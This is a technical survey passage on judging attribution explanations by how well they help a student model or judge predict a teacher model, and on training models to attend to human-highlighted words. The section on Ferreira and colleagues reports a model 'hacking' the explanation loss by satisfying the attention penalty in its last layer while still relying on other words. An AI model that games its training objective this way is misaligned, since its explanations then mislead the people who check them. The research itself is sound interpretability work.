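The prompt experiments measured whether explanations lead a model to more correct answers. Another way to judge an explanation is by its simulatability, or how well it helps someone predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) used a second model to make these predictions. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model, once from the teacher's answers alone and once from its answers plus explanations. If the explanations contain useful information about the teacher, the student trained with them should agree with the teacher more often on new inputs. Simulation accuracy is the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

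Pruthi and colleagues compare the student model to a graduate school applicant. Applicants can study past applications and their outcomes, but they would learn more if the admissions committee also gave its reasons. A reason such as "we received too many applications" wouldn't help, because it applies equally to every rejection.

The student receives explanations only during training, which prevents a form of leakage that affected earlier tests. Suppose an explanation method marks the first tenth of a review whenever the teacher's answer is "positive" and the second tenth whenever it is "negative". A student given these marks at test time could predict the teacher's answers perfectly from the marks' position alone. Without them, it has to use what it learned about reviews during training. The student could also reproduce the teacher's answers if the explanation contained all of the teacher's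 weights, so Pruthi and colleagues allow only explanations that a person could read and use students with several different architectures.

### Two ways to learn from a highlight

One way to use a highlight is explanation regularization, applied here to the student's attention:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda \sum_j e_j \log\frac{e_j}{a_j}$$

Here aⱼ is the share of the student's attention on token j, eⱼ is the target share, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target is divided equally among the highlighted tokens, with almost nothing elsewhere. If two words are highlighted, each should get half. Before multiplication by λ, the penalty is log 5, or about 1.6, if the student gives each word 0.1, and about 0.2 if it gives each 0.4. In BERT, aⱼ is the last layer's attention to token j from the position the classifier reads, averaged over all heads.

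The other way, multitask learning, gives the student a second task. It must predict the label and also mark the highlighted tokens:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\log p(\hat{y}_i \mid x_i) + \log p(e_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

where ŷᵢ is the teacher's answer to input xᵢ and eᵢ is the highlight. Both tasks use the same BERT weights, so learning to find the important words may also improve the features that the classifier uses.

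Pruthi and colleagues first tried both methods with human teachers, who had labelled film reviews and marked the parts that would encourage or discourage a viewer. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT-base student, in percent.

| Training reviews | Labels only | Highlights by multitask learning | Highlights by attention loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 81.5 |
| 900 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
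| 1,200 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.0 |

With the attention loss, 600 highlighted reviews were slightly more useful than 1,200 reviews with labels only. Whether that saves work depends on how long highlighting takes. In the annotation study that Hartmann and Sonntag cite, marking highlights took twice as long as labelling, so the two options would take about the same time.

Pruthi and colleagues removed highlights at random, in steps from none to all, and retrained the student each time. The student's accuracy fell as more highlights were removed, with a correlation of −0.72. The highlights therefore accounted for some of the benefit, although removing them is milder damage than putting them on the wrong words.

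A second experiment, on question answering, shows how much a highlight loses by leaving out the relations between words. Experts had linked phrases in each question to phrases in a passage that refer to the same thing. For a question about who voices Mabel on the series Gravity Falls, they linked "mabel" to "Mabel Pines" and the question's mention of the series to the passage's. Pruthi and colleagues turned these links into an ordinary highlight, which marks every linked word but doesn't record which word goes with which. They also used the links in a separate alignment loss that rewards attention from each question phrase to its partner in the passage.

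With 500 training examples, the student's F1 score was 28.9 without explanations, 31.2 with the ordinary highlight in the attention loss, and 37.3 with the links. F1 measures the overlap in words between the student's answer and the correct one. With 2,500 examples, the scores were 49.0, 52.6 and 54.0. The links therefore added about 6 points over the ordinary highlight with 500 examples and 1.4 with 2,500, though part of this gap may come from the different forms of the two losses. Multitask learning scored 29.7 and 49.2, almost the same as training without explanations.

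Pruthi and colleagues explain the weak multitask results by the small number of examples, since the student has to learn to mark tokens before it can benefit from doing so. Where each method acts in the network probably matters too. The classifier reads a mixture of token vectors, and the attention loss controls the proportions of that mixture, so it changes how the student computes the label. It can take effect from the first training step and adds no new parameters. In multitask learning, the classifier doesn't have to use the words that the marking layer has learned to find, so the student can become good at both tasks separately.

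### Which attributions teach a student best

For the main experiment, Pruthi and colleagues replaced the human teachers with a BERT-base classifier that correctly labels 93.5 percent of IMDb film reviews. They used seven attribution methods to explain its predictions. Each method marked the top 10 percent of tokens in every review, so that none could pass more information to the student by marking more words. As controls, they used random tokens and the code that gives away the label by position.

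The table shows simulation accuracy for three combinations of student and training method. The BiLSTM is an older type of network that reads text in order, and this version has no attention. The last column gives each method's comprehensiveness, which is the drop in the teacher's confidence after deleting the marked words.

| Source of the highlights | BERT-base, attention loss, 1,000 reviews | BERT-base, multitask, 4,000 reviews | BiLSTM, multitask, 4,000 reviews | Comprehensiveness |
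|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 71.1 | – |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 0.04 |
| Code for the label | 82.8 | 93.4 | 77.4 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 77.1 | 0.32 |
| Gradient size | 91.6 | 94.3 | 77.3 | 0.11 |
| Gradient times input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 77.0 | 0.06 |
| DeepLift | 92.0 | 92.0 | 74.8 | 0.06 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 79.5 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 78.8 | 0.17 |
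| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 78.1 | 0.28 |

Attention highlights helped the BERT students most, and integrated gradients and layer conductance (which adds up importance scores for the neurons of an early layer) also did well overall. The student already agreed with the teacher on 91.5 percent of reviews, which left less room for gains as large as the 6 points from human highlights. Attention highlights removed about 28 percent of the remaining disagreements in the first column, compared with the roughly 24 percent of the student's errors that human highlights removed with 600 reviews.

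One objection is that attention highlights suit an attention loss, especially when teacher and student are both BERT. Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention also did well under multitask learning, even with the BiLSTM student, which has no attention to regularize. The BERT results support them, since attention highlights beat random ones by almost 2 points. The BiLSTM results are weaker evidence than they seem. With 4,000 reviews, attention highlights raised that student's accuracy by 7 points, but random tokens raised it by 4.7 and the useless code by 6.3, so most of the gain apparently came from having a second task at all. The evidence for attention is stronger with 8,000 reviews, where accuracy was 88.3 with attention highlights, 86.4 with random tokens and 85.1 with no highlights.

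The methods also differ in which words they rank as most important. LIME and integrated gradients had 0.16 of their top tokens in common, compared with 0.10 expected for two random selections. In a 200-token review where each method marks 20 tokens, that is an overlap of about three tokens instead of two. Integrated gradients and layer conductance had the highest overlap, at 0.49, and no other pair exceeded 0.30. A model trained on a teacher's attributions would therefore be guided towards largely different words depending on the method.

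LIME is the clearest case of a method that does well on one measure and badly on another. Deleting the words it picked out reduced the teacher's confidence more than deleting any other method's, and keeping only those words preserved the confidence best. Yet LIME did not help the BERT-base student in the first column. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the removal tests favour LIME because it fits its scores to texts with words missing, which those tests also use. Overall, their rankings of the methods agreed only moderately with those from the removal tests, with an average rank correlation of 0.39 (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none).

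Pruthi and colleagues' rankings also depend on the student. The rankings hardly changed with the size and training settings of one kind of student (a correlation of 0.95), but the average correlation across all combinations of student and training method was 0.52. With multitask learning, DeepLift ranked near the top for BERT-large and near the bottom for BERT-base.

In a later paper, *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed a teacher's attribution scores directly into the attention of a smaller student translation model. Attention was again among the three best sources of scores, while integrated gradients and DeepLift helped less, and did so less consistently. The student sees the scores at test time, and for part of the analysis the researchers computed them from the correct translation. The scores can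 therefore leak the answer, which Pruthi and colleagues set out to prevent, so the results are useful only for comparing attribution methods with one another.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues then trained another transformer to reproduce each method's scores. The methods whose three highest-scoring tokens it reproduced more accurately had also helped the student more, and attention scores were the easiest to reproduce. Attention scores may therefore help the student because a transformer can learn them easily, whether or not they describe the teacher especially well.

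*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) optimises explanations directly for how well they teach a student model. A transformer has many attention heads, and averaging them all is an arbitrary way to get one score per token. The method instead gives each of the teacher's heads a weight and adjusts the weights according to how well a student trained on the resulting explanations predicts the teacher on inputs without explanations. The teacher doesn't change. Many of the weights become zero, so the final explanation uses only some of the heads. On tasks with text and images, students learned the teacher's behaviour better from these explanations than from gradients or ordinary averaged attention. The explanations were also closer to what people would mark. But the method selects explanations only for how well they help the student, which gives no extra reason to think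 they are faithful to the teacher.

These results did not carry over to human students. Pruthi and colleagues showed 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews each, with the teacher's predictions and with words highlighted by attention, by LIME or at random. The workers then guessed the teacher's predictions on 20 reviews without highlights. They were right 69 percent of the time after seeing attention highlights, 68 percent after LIME and 75 percent after random ones, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Forty examples may be too few for anyone to learn how a model tends to answer, since the machine students in the table of attribution methods had at least a thousand. But more examples don't always make explanations more useful. In question answering with a machine teacher, the alignment loss added 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 with 4,000 and nothing with 16,000.

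### Verbalized attributions against written rationales

Pruthi and colleagues compared only explanations of the same format. They note that comparing highlights with sentences would require both to convey a similar amount of information. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth turned attributions into prose and compared them with two kinds of free-text rationale.

Their main test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a model's explanation of one answer helps a reader predict its answers to related questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins as well. If it does, the explanation led the reader to the right prediction, even though not all birds can fly.

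Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages. Both questions in a pair concern the same passage, and some questions have no answer in it. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered both questions. A judge, GPT-5-mini, received the first question and the model's answer to it, then predicted the model's answer to the second. It made each prediction twice, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with an explanation. The gain is the change, when the explanation is added, in the percentage of predictions that exactly match the model's answer.

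The attributions come from MExGen, which perturbs parts of the passage and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes, here using a variant of Shapley values. It scores whole sentences first, then the words of the highest-scoring sentence. A fixed template presents the top sentence, the top token, or both. In a further version, another model rewrites these attributions as one fluent sentence. The target model also wrote two rationales, one post-hoc and one as a chain of thought.

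| Explanation shown to the judge | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Post-hoc rationale | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Top token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Attributions that named a sentence therefore did better than one kind of rationale and worse than the other. Length doesn't account for this. For Llama, the sentence explanations averaged 36 words, the chains of thought 31 and the post-hoc rationales 26.

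The choice of unit, token or sentence, mattered more than anything else about the attributions. Asked who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805, for example, the model answers "Arthur Woolf". The top token is "Arthur", which the judge has already seen in the answer. The top sentence says that Woolf was a British engineer who invented a way of reducing heating and cooling in 1804 and patented his engine in 1805. Listing two or three tokens was hardly better than listing one, with gains that stayed between about 0 and 2 points.

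Adding the top token to the top sentence cut Llama's gain from 16.9 points to 8.9. The longer explanation contains strictly more information about the model, so a judge learning how the model works should have done at least as well with it. The drop suggests that the judge used the sentence for something else.

### What the judge could not see

The judge apparently did not have the passage. According to the appendix, it saw only the first question, the model's answer and the follow-up question, and the prompts printed there have no place for a passage. The target model did have the passage when it answered. Any explanation that quotes the passage then gives the judge facts it otherwise lacks, and these can help it predict the target model's answers even if the explanation contains no information about the model.

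Suppose the follow-up asks when Woolf invented his method of reducing heating and cooling. The quoted sentence contains the date, so the judge can find the answer and assume that the model found it too. The rewritten version mentions only the 1805 patent. Templates do preserve the attribution evidence better than rewriting does, as Hong and Roth conclude, but much of what they preserve is text from the passage. The weak result for post-hoc rationales fits this explanation, since they mostly restate the answer and the fact behind it.

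In a control for Llama, quoting a random sentence raised exact matches by 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the top-scoring sentence. Hong and Roth take the difference of more than 12 points as evidence that the attribution scores carry meaningful information. The difference shows that the choice of sentence matters, but the attribution method may not be needed to make that choice. The top-scoring sentence will usually be the one with the answer to the first question, and the follow-up often concerns nearby facts. A harder control would quote the sentence that contains the model's answer, found by a simple text search. If that worked equally well, the scores would have given the judge no information beyond what was already in the answer and the passage.

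The gain from sentence explanations also depends heavily on the judge. When Hong and Roth repeated the Llama tests with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge instead of GPT-5-mini, this gain fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from chains of thought fell only from 24.0 to 17.9. With sentence explanations, the two judges agreed only 40 percent of the time on whether the model would give an answer or reply that the question had none, compared with 77 percent with chains of thought. A judge without the passage must decide whether missing information means that the question is unanswerable, and the two judges seem to have decided this differently.

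Other studies have also found that a model's own explanations vary in value. Hong and Roth ran the two-phase test with both people and models as readers in an earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations improved predictions, for example raising accuracy in predicting Qwen 3 0.6B from 65.7 to 69.5 percent. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), explanations from two other Qwen models helped none of the five predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident claims about the model's behaviour that were often wrong.

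### Chains of thought that transfer between models

Chains of thought could also help the judge mainly by conveying the passage's content, since Hong and Roth prompted the models to cite evidence from the passage step by step. To see how much of a chain is specific to the model that wrote it, they showed the judge one model's chain and asked it to predict another model's answers.

| Model whose answers the judge predicts | With Llama's chains | With Mistral's chains | With Qwen's chains |
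|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +24.0 | +19.0 | +22.8 |
| Mistral-7B | +16.3 | +18.4 | +17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +20.1 | +21.8 | +22.3 |

A model's own chains were always the most useful, but chains borrowed from other models kept about nine tenths of the gain on average. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from reasoning about the task and a smaller part from information about the particular model. That seems right, because if two models usually give the same correct answer, an explanation that leads the judge to that answer will predict both of them. An overall average mostly hides the cases that would distinguish the models, which are those where they answer differently.

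The rows of the earlier table are also hard to compare because the attributions explain answers the model gave to a plain prompt, while the chains come from a prompt that made it reason first. Reasoning can change a model's answers, so the judge may have had somewhat different behaviour to predict in each case. A model that reasons more carefully may also be easier to predict simply because it makes fewer odd mistakes.

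### Training a student on the same explanations

Hong and Roth then followed Pruthi and colleagues more closely and trained a student, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate each target model. This test removes the problem of the missing passage, because the student reads the passage and the question and never sees the teacher's explanation at test time. Both versions of the student write an answer and an explanation. Training scores one version only on the answer tokens and the other on both:

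$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the first version, so both students use the same output format and a gain can't come just from one student writing more. The table shows how many points training on explanations added to exact matches with the teacher's answers.

| Explanation used as target text | Teacher: Llama-3-8B | Teacher: Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
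| Chain of thought | +15.3 | +3.3 |
| Post-hoc rationale | +0.5 | +4.3 |
| Top sentence | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Top sentence and token | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Top token | −0.8 | 0.0 |

With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, the three kinds of attribution added between 0.0 and 0.2 points. The top sentence, which had helped the judge by 10 to 17 points, was thus little or no help as training material with any of the three teachers. This would make sense if it had helped the judge mainly by supplying text from the passage, which the student already has. The result doesn't prove this, because the explanation also changed from something the model reads to something it must learn to write.

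Hong and Roth point out that the results for chains of thought are harder to explain by leakage. These results also vary between models. Llama's chains contributed almost five times as much as Mistral's, although the two had been much closer in the judge test, and for Mistral the post-hoc rationales did slightly better than the chains. Hong and Roth describe chains of thought as the only type that consistently helped. They also report that the rankings from the two tests correlate best for chains and poorly, or even negatively, for attributions in templates. Each correlation is based on only six points, from three models and two measures.

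Four of the nine attribution results are exactly zero, and two more amount to one or two questions out of 1,204. Separately trained models rarely match so closely. Training on the attribution sentences may have barely changed the students' answers. If so, the students learned almost nothing from the attributions, and the results don't show whether there was anything useful to learn.

There are good reasons to expect this channel to fail. The target text is a fixed phrase followed by a sentence copied from the passage, so the student only has to find the sentence that contains its answer, which it can probably do already. The appendix also shows the output as an answer followed by an explanation. If the student generated them in this order, the explanation could not influence the answer, and any benefit would have to come through the shared weights. The multitask student in Pruthi and colleagues'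 experiments was in the same position, because it had to learn to mark words but nothing required it to use them to predict the label.

A chain of thought can teach the student to compare a question with the passage, which copying does not. Many SQuAD 2.0 questions are unanswerable because of a small mismatch with the passage. For example, one question asks what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, but the passage dates the proclamation to 2014. To reject the question, the student has to compare the two dates. A chain can state that comparison, whereas a highlight can at best mark the date in the passage. If Llama's chains helped in this way, the gain should be concentrated in the unanswerable questions, but the overall scores can't show whether it is.

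The attention loss avoids the problem of copying because the student only has to use the important words when it computes the label, not describe them. The loss penalizes the student directly if it doesn't use them. Hong and Roth's students learned from target text alone. Their results are evidence against putting attributions into sentences for a student to imitate, but they don't show whether the same sentence scores would have helped if used to train the student's attention.

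## Training a model to rely on the words people marked

Explanation regularization trains a model both to give the correct label and to produce an attribution map that matches a human highlight. According to *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then making them match what people know about a task should make the behaviour match too. Later studies have tested that condition by checking whether a model whose map matches the highlight more closely also relies more on the marked words.

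### How the penalty works

As in the student experiments, the total loss is the label loss plus a penalty, weighted by λ, for the distance between the model's attribution map and the highlight. The highlight can come from annotators, a list of relevant words or a written explanation, and the model needs it only during training. The attribution method has to be differentiable, so that training can adjust the model's weights to bring the map closer to the highlight, and fast enough to run on every example. Common choices are gradient times input and the attention weights of the last layer.

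Suppose an annotator marks "dull" in the review "A dull film throughout", which sets the target to 1 for "dull" and 0 for the other words (the numbers in this example are invented). The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, so the label loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11. Its attention to the four words is 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. If the distance is the mean absolute error, it equals (0.2 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.35, and with λ = 1 the total loss is 0.46. If the attention shifts to 0.05, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05 while the predicted probability stays at 0.9, the distance drops to 0.1 and the total to 0.21. The penalty therefore rewards attention that is closer to the annotation, whether or not the model now decides differently.

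The idea goes back to *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), in which Ross and colleagues penalized wrong reasons instead of rewarding right ones. A person marks the input features that should not matter, and training shrinks the model's gradients there. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) gives the penalty as

$$L_{\text{expl}} = \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(M_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2$$

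where x_nd is input number d of example n, ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and M_nd is 1 for a feature marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The advice for setting λ is to keep the two parts of the loss at a similar size. Ross and colleagues report that the penalty helped models learn rules that generalized, even when the training data fitted more than one rule.

Shrinking a gradient doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature, because a feature can matter even where its gradient is zero, as in the earlier flat-curve example. *Right for Better Reasons* raises the related objection that input gradients only approximate the model's decision boundary. It instead constrains influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction.

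### Gains on unfamiliar data

A shortcut that works on the training data usually works on test data from the same source too, so ordinary test accuracy can't show whether highlights have removed it. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) proposed three kinds of out-of-domain test. An unseen-dataset test keeps the task but changes the material, for example from short film reviews to restaurant reviews. A contrast set adds copies of real examples with small edits that change the meaning, such as "big dog" to "small dog". Contrast consistency is the percentage of examples for which the model labels the original and every edited version correctly. Functional tests use sentences built from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or ignoring typing errors.

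Joshi and colleagues trained BigBird-Base, a transformer for long texts, on SST, which contains short excerpts from film reviews. The SST highlights come from people's sentiment ratings of individual phrases, so nobody marked them directly as reasons for a label. The experiments compared three sources of attribution maps and six distance measures, with three training runs for each combination. The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained with mean absolute error as the distance measure, which gave the best overall results on sentiment. The last column shows contrast consistency on IMDb film reviews.

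| Map and target | SST (in-domain) | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | IMDb contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| Gradient times input, SST highlights | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| Attention, SST highlights | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 81.3 |
| Gradient times input, word lists | 94.5 | 92.0 | 94.1 | 95.8 | 83.5 |

In-domain accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the unseen datasets rose by 1 to 6 points. The largest gain, on Movies, is the least certain, because the unregularized model's accuracy on that dataset had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across the three runs. With SST highlights, a one-sided Welch t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives p-values between about 0.1 and 0.15 for both kinds of map on all three unseen datasets. But Joshi and colleagues, who used the same test, describe many of their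 out-of-domain gains as statistically significant.

The second task was natural language inference. A model trained on e-SNLI scored 46.2 (macro F1) on the unseen dataset MNLI without a penalty and 55.3 with the best combination of attribution method and loss. That combination was gradient times input with the "order loss", which only requires every highlighted word to score above every other word. This gain was statistically significant. On contrast sets, gradient times input with the mean absolute error raised accuracy from 46.2 to 52.4 percent on the original sentences and from 43.7 to 52.0 percent on the edited ones, but consistency, the share of sets the model got completely right, rose only from 16.8 to 17.5 percent. Consistency should have risen much more if the model had learned to use the decisive words.

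The best settings also varied by task. The order loss did best on MNLI but lowered accuracy on Movies to 84.5 when used with gradient times input. Scores on Movies ranged from 74.7 to 94.5 with maps from a separately trained extractor, depending on the distance measure. A developer with only in-domain data would struggle to choose among these settings, because they had nearly the same accuracy on SST.

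The last row of the table shows the results of replacing the SST highlights with general lists of sentiment words and marking any word in a review that appears on a list. This worked about as well as the highlights on the unseen datasets and slightly better on the contrast sets, but worse on the functional tests. So for sentiment, most of the benefit doesn't seem to require anyone to judge which words matter in a particular review.

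Joshi and colleagues also varied how many training examples had highlights. When they chose the examples at random, accuracy on Movies was 89.8 with no highlights, 92.4 with highlights on 5 percent of the examples, 86.2 with 15 percent, 89.8 with 50 percent and 95.5 with all of them. This is not the steady rise one would expect if the model were gradually learning which words matter. Highlighting the 5 percent of examples for which a model trained without the penalty had the lowest top importance scores gave 96.5, as good as highlighting all of them. On the functional tests, the model beat the one trained without the penalty only when every example had highlights.

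A final experiment started with 1,000 labelled reviews and compared ways of spending more annotation time. Labelling a new review took about 141 seconds, highlighting one that already had a label took 110, and doing both took 263. On unseen datasets, 30 minutes of highlighting (16 reviews) helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 reviews). Sixteen highlights seem too few to teach a model which words matter in general. Small batches of new labels lowered accuracy, which may partly explain the result. Perhaps the new annotators judged reviews differently from the original ones. Highlighting had no such advantage on the contrast sets, where consistency was 71.8 with no extra annotation, 72.2 after 30 minutes of highlighting and 73.4 after 24 hours of highlighting, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Forty-eight hours of labelling raised consistency to 77.1.

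### Better maps without more reliance

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, asked whether the penalty makes a model rely more on the highlighted words. They trained a version of BigBird on SST with the mean absolute error, as Joshi and colleagues had done, but with 15 runs per setting. They then examined each trained model with attribution methods they had not used to train it.

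Their main measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen highlighted token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen token outside the highlight. An AUC of 50% means the map is unrelated to the highlight. The table gives the AUC of five maps on SST for models trained in different ways, and each model's F1 score on Movies. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, while ALTI and DecompX trace how each token's information passes through the network.

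| Training | Last-layer attention | Attention rollout | Gradient times input | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 93.1 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 92.7 |
| Last-layer attention, close match required | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 90.6 |
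| Rollout, close match required | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 89.6 |

The penalty on last-layer attention more than doubled the AUC of the attention map. ALTI's score rose slightly, and the other three maps' scores didn't change. Tests at each layer showed that the highlighted words had gained attention only in the last layer. Ferreira and colleagues call this "hacking" the explanation loss, because the model satisfies the penalty but shows little sign of relying more on those words.

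A transformer's last layer can attend only to the marked words while the model still relies on other words or punctuation, because earlier layers have already moved information between positions. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat an exclamation mark as a sign of praise, and people have marked the word "dull". An early layer can copy information about the exclamation mark into the vector at the position of "dull". The last layer can then give all its attention to "dull" and still use the information about the exclamation mark.

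Rollout covers every layer, so this trick should be harder, but in ordinary training the penalty on rollout barely changed even the rollout map. The label loss and the explanation loss conflict, and Ferreira and colleagues chose their settings by classification performance. To test the effect of a close match between the rollout map and the marked words, they minimized the label loss while keeping the explanation loss near the lowest value they could reach by training on it alone.

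With this condition on rollout, all five maps moved towards the highlights, which is good evidence that the model had come to rely more on those words. It also shows that the methods can detect such a change, so the nearly flat results for the attention penalty aren't simply due to insensitive methods. But the model's F1 score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on SST, and it also fell on all four unseen datasets. Training the model to match the highlights closely on gradient times input did more damage, cutting the Movies score to 75.8, with large differences between runs.

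The ordinary attention penalty improved out-of-domain results, but by less than in Joshi and colleagues' three-run experiments. The average gain was 2.1 points on Movies and at most 0.7 on the other datasets. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs having unusually poor results. Across runs, models whose maps matched the highlights more closely did not do better on unseen data, so the penalty seems to make training more dependable for some reason other than closer matching.

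These results don't show that relying on the right words is harmful in general. The target gives every highlighted token the same importance and every other token none, and a person who followed it literally would also misread some reviews. A model might benefit from a more moderate push toward the highlighted words. Still, when Ferreira and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 100, the label loss rose as the explanation loss fell, so they found no sign that learning the highlights helps a model learn the labels. They studied one pretrained model and one task.

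### Random words as a control

If the penalty mainly makes training more dependable, random words might work as well as the words people marked. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* by replacing each human highlight with the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. They trained BERT and a related model, DeBERTa, to classify sentiment, hate speech and stances on political topics, using five loss functions and training data ranging from 100 examples to the full sets.

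Random words often helped as much as human highlights. With 500 IMDb reviews, BERT scored 74 without a penalty (F1, converted here to a scale of 0 to 100). With KL divergence as the loss function for the penalty, it scored 92 with either human highlights or random words. Which did better varied across the other loss functions.

Comparing human words with random words is more reliable than comparing either with no penalty. An automatic search set the learning rate for each setting. For BERT without a penalty, trained on 100 SST excerpts, it set a rate of 0.0000001, which is too low for the model to learn much. One of the penalized versions had a rate 400 times higher. Some of the largest apparent gains in the smallest experiments may therefore come from the learning rate.

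Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the penalty adds noise, which stops a model from memorizing its training data. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could learn them only by memorizing. Models without a penalty soon began to overfit, whereas the penalized models did not converge, and penalties based on human-marked words and random words gave similar curves. On SST, the attention maps again changed without a matching change in the SHAP scores (estimates of Shapley values). Training on the full dataset with human highlights and KL divergence raised the AUC of BERT's attention from 49 to 83, while the AUC of its SHAP scores fell from 64 to 61.

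The form of the target may also have made training on human-marked words more like training on random ones. Herrewijnen and colleagues converted each highlight into attention shares with a softmax, which gave a highlighted token only about 2.7 times the share of an unhighlighted one. The average IMDb review in their data has 489 tokens, 33 of them highlighted. A model that matched the target perfectly would therefore give the highlighted tokens about 16 percent of its attention, compared with 7 percent if attention were spread evenly. In Pruthi and colleagues' student experiments, which used much sharper targets, random words did not help BERT when used in the attention loss.

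Human highlights did have a clear advantage when the training data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues took 500 IMDb reviews and altered the punctuation in 25, 50 or 75 percent of them. In the altered positive reviews, they changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark, and in the altered negative reviews, they changed every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark. They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the pattern reversed, which a model that followed the punctuation would get wrong. The table gives F1 scores for the two loss functions they examined most closely, squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa.

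| Model and share of altered training reviews | Test reviews | No penalty | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25% | Unaltered | 89 | 90 | 86 |
| BERT, 25% | Reversed | 7 | 27 | 9 |
| BERT, 75% | Unaltered | 55 | 83 | 57 |
| BERT, 75% | Reversed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | Unaltered | 89 | 89 | 94 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | Reversed | 51 | 73 | 52 |
| DeBERTa, 75% | Unaltered | 88 | 94 | 93 |
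| DeBERTa, 75% | Reversed | 5 | 37 | 20 |

The random words never included the altered punctuation, so both penalties pushed attention away from it. The extra benefit of human highlights must therefore come from the words they marked. But BERT trained with 75 percent altered reviews still got almost every reversed review wrong. It had apparently learned more about sentiment words, which helped when the punctuation gave no signal, but it still followed the punctuation when the two conflicted. Raising λ improved the results on reversed reviews with human highlights. The choice of loss also mattered. With the order loss, BERT scored 76 with human highlights and 77 with random words on the unaltered reviews in the 75 percent condition.

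### Which tasks and highlights benefit

Sentiment words are easy to list, so results on reviews may not carry over to other tasks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) applied attention regularization to six datasets: SST, e-SNLI, one on hate speech, one on recognizing arguments and two on grammatical or named phrases. Several datasets had more than one version, making 14 tasks in total. The four models each had 110 to 160 million parameters. BERT and ModernBERT process text in both directions, while Pythia and GPT-Neo process it from left to right, as most text-generating models do.

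| Model | Tasks with a higher average score | Of these, consistent gains |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0% |

Kamp and colleagues counted a gain as consistent if it remained when they resampled the three runs of each model. The percentages correspond to 5, 3, 2 and 0 tasks, so only 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task showed a consistent gain. The clearest example was BERT on argument recognition, where regularization raised the F1 score by 14 percent when the test topics differed from the training topics, but by only 1 percent when they were the same. The other three models had no reliable gain on unfamiliar topics.

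Highlights with better sufficiency, meaning a smaller drop in confidence, did not reliably make better training material. Across datasets, the correlation between sufficiency and the benefit of regularization was −0.49 for BERT, which is in the expected direction but far from significant with six data points. The correlation was weak or absent for the other models.

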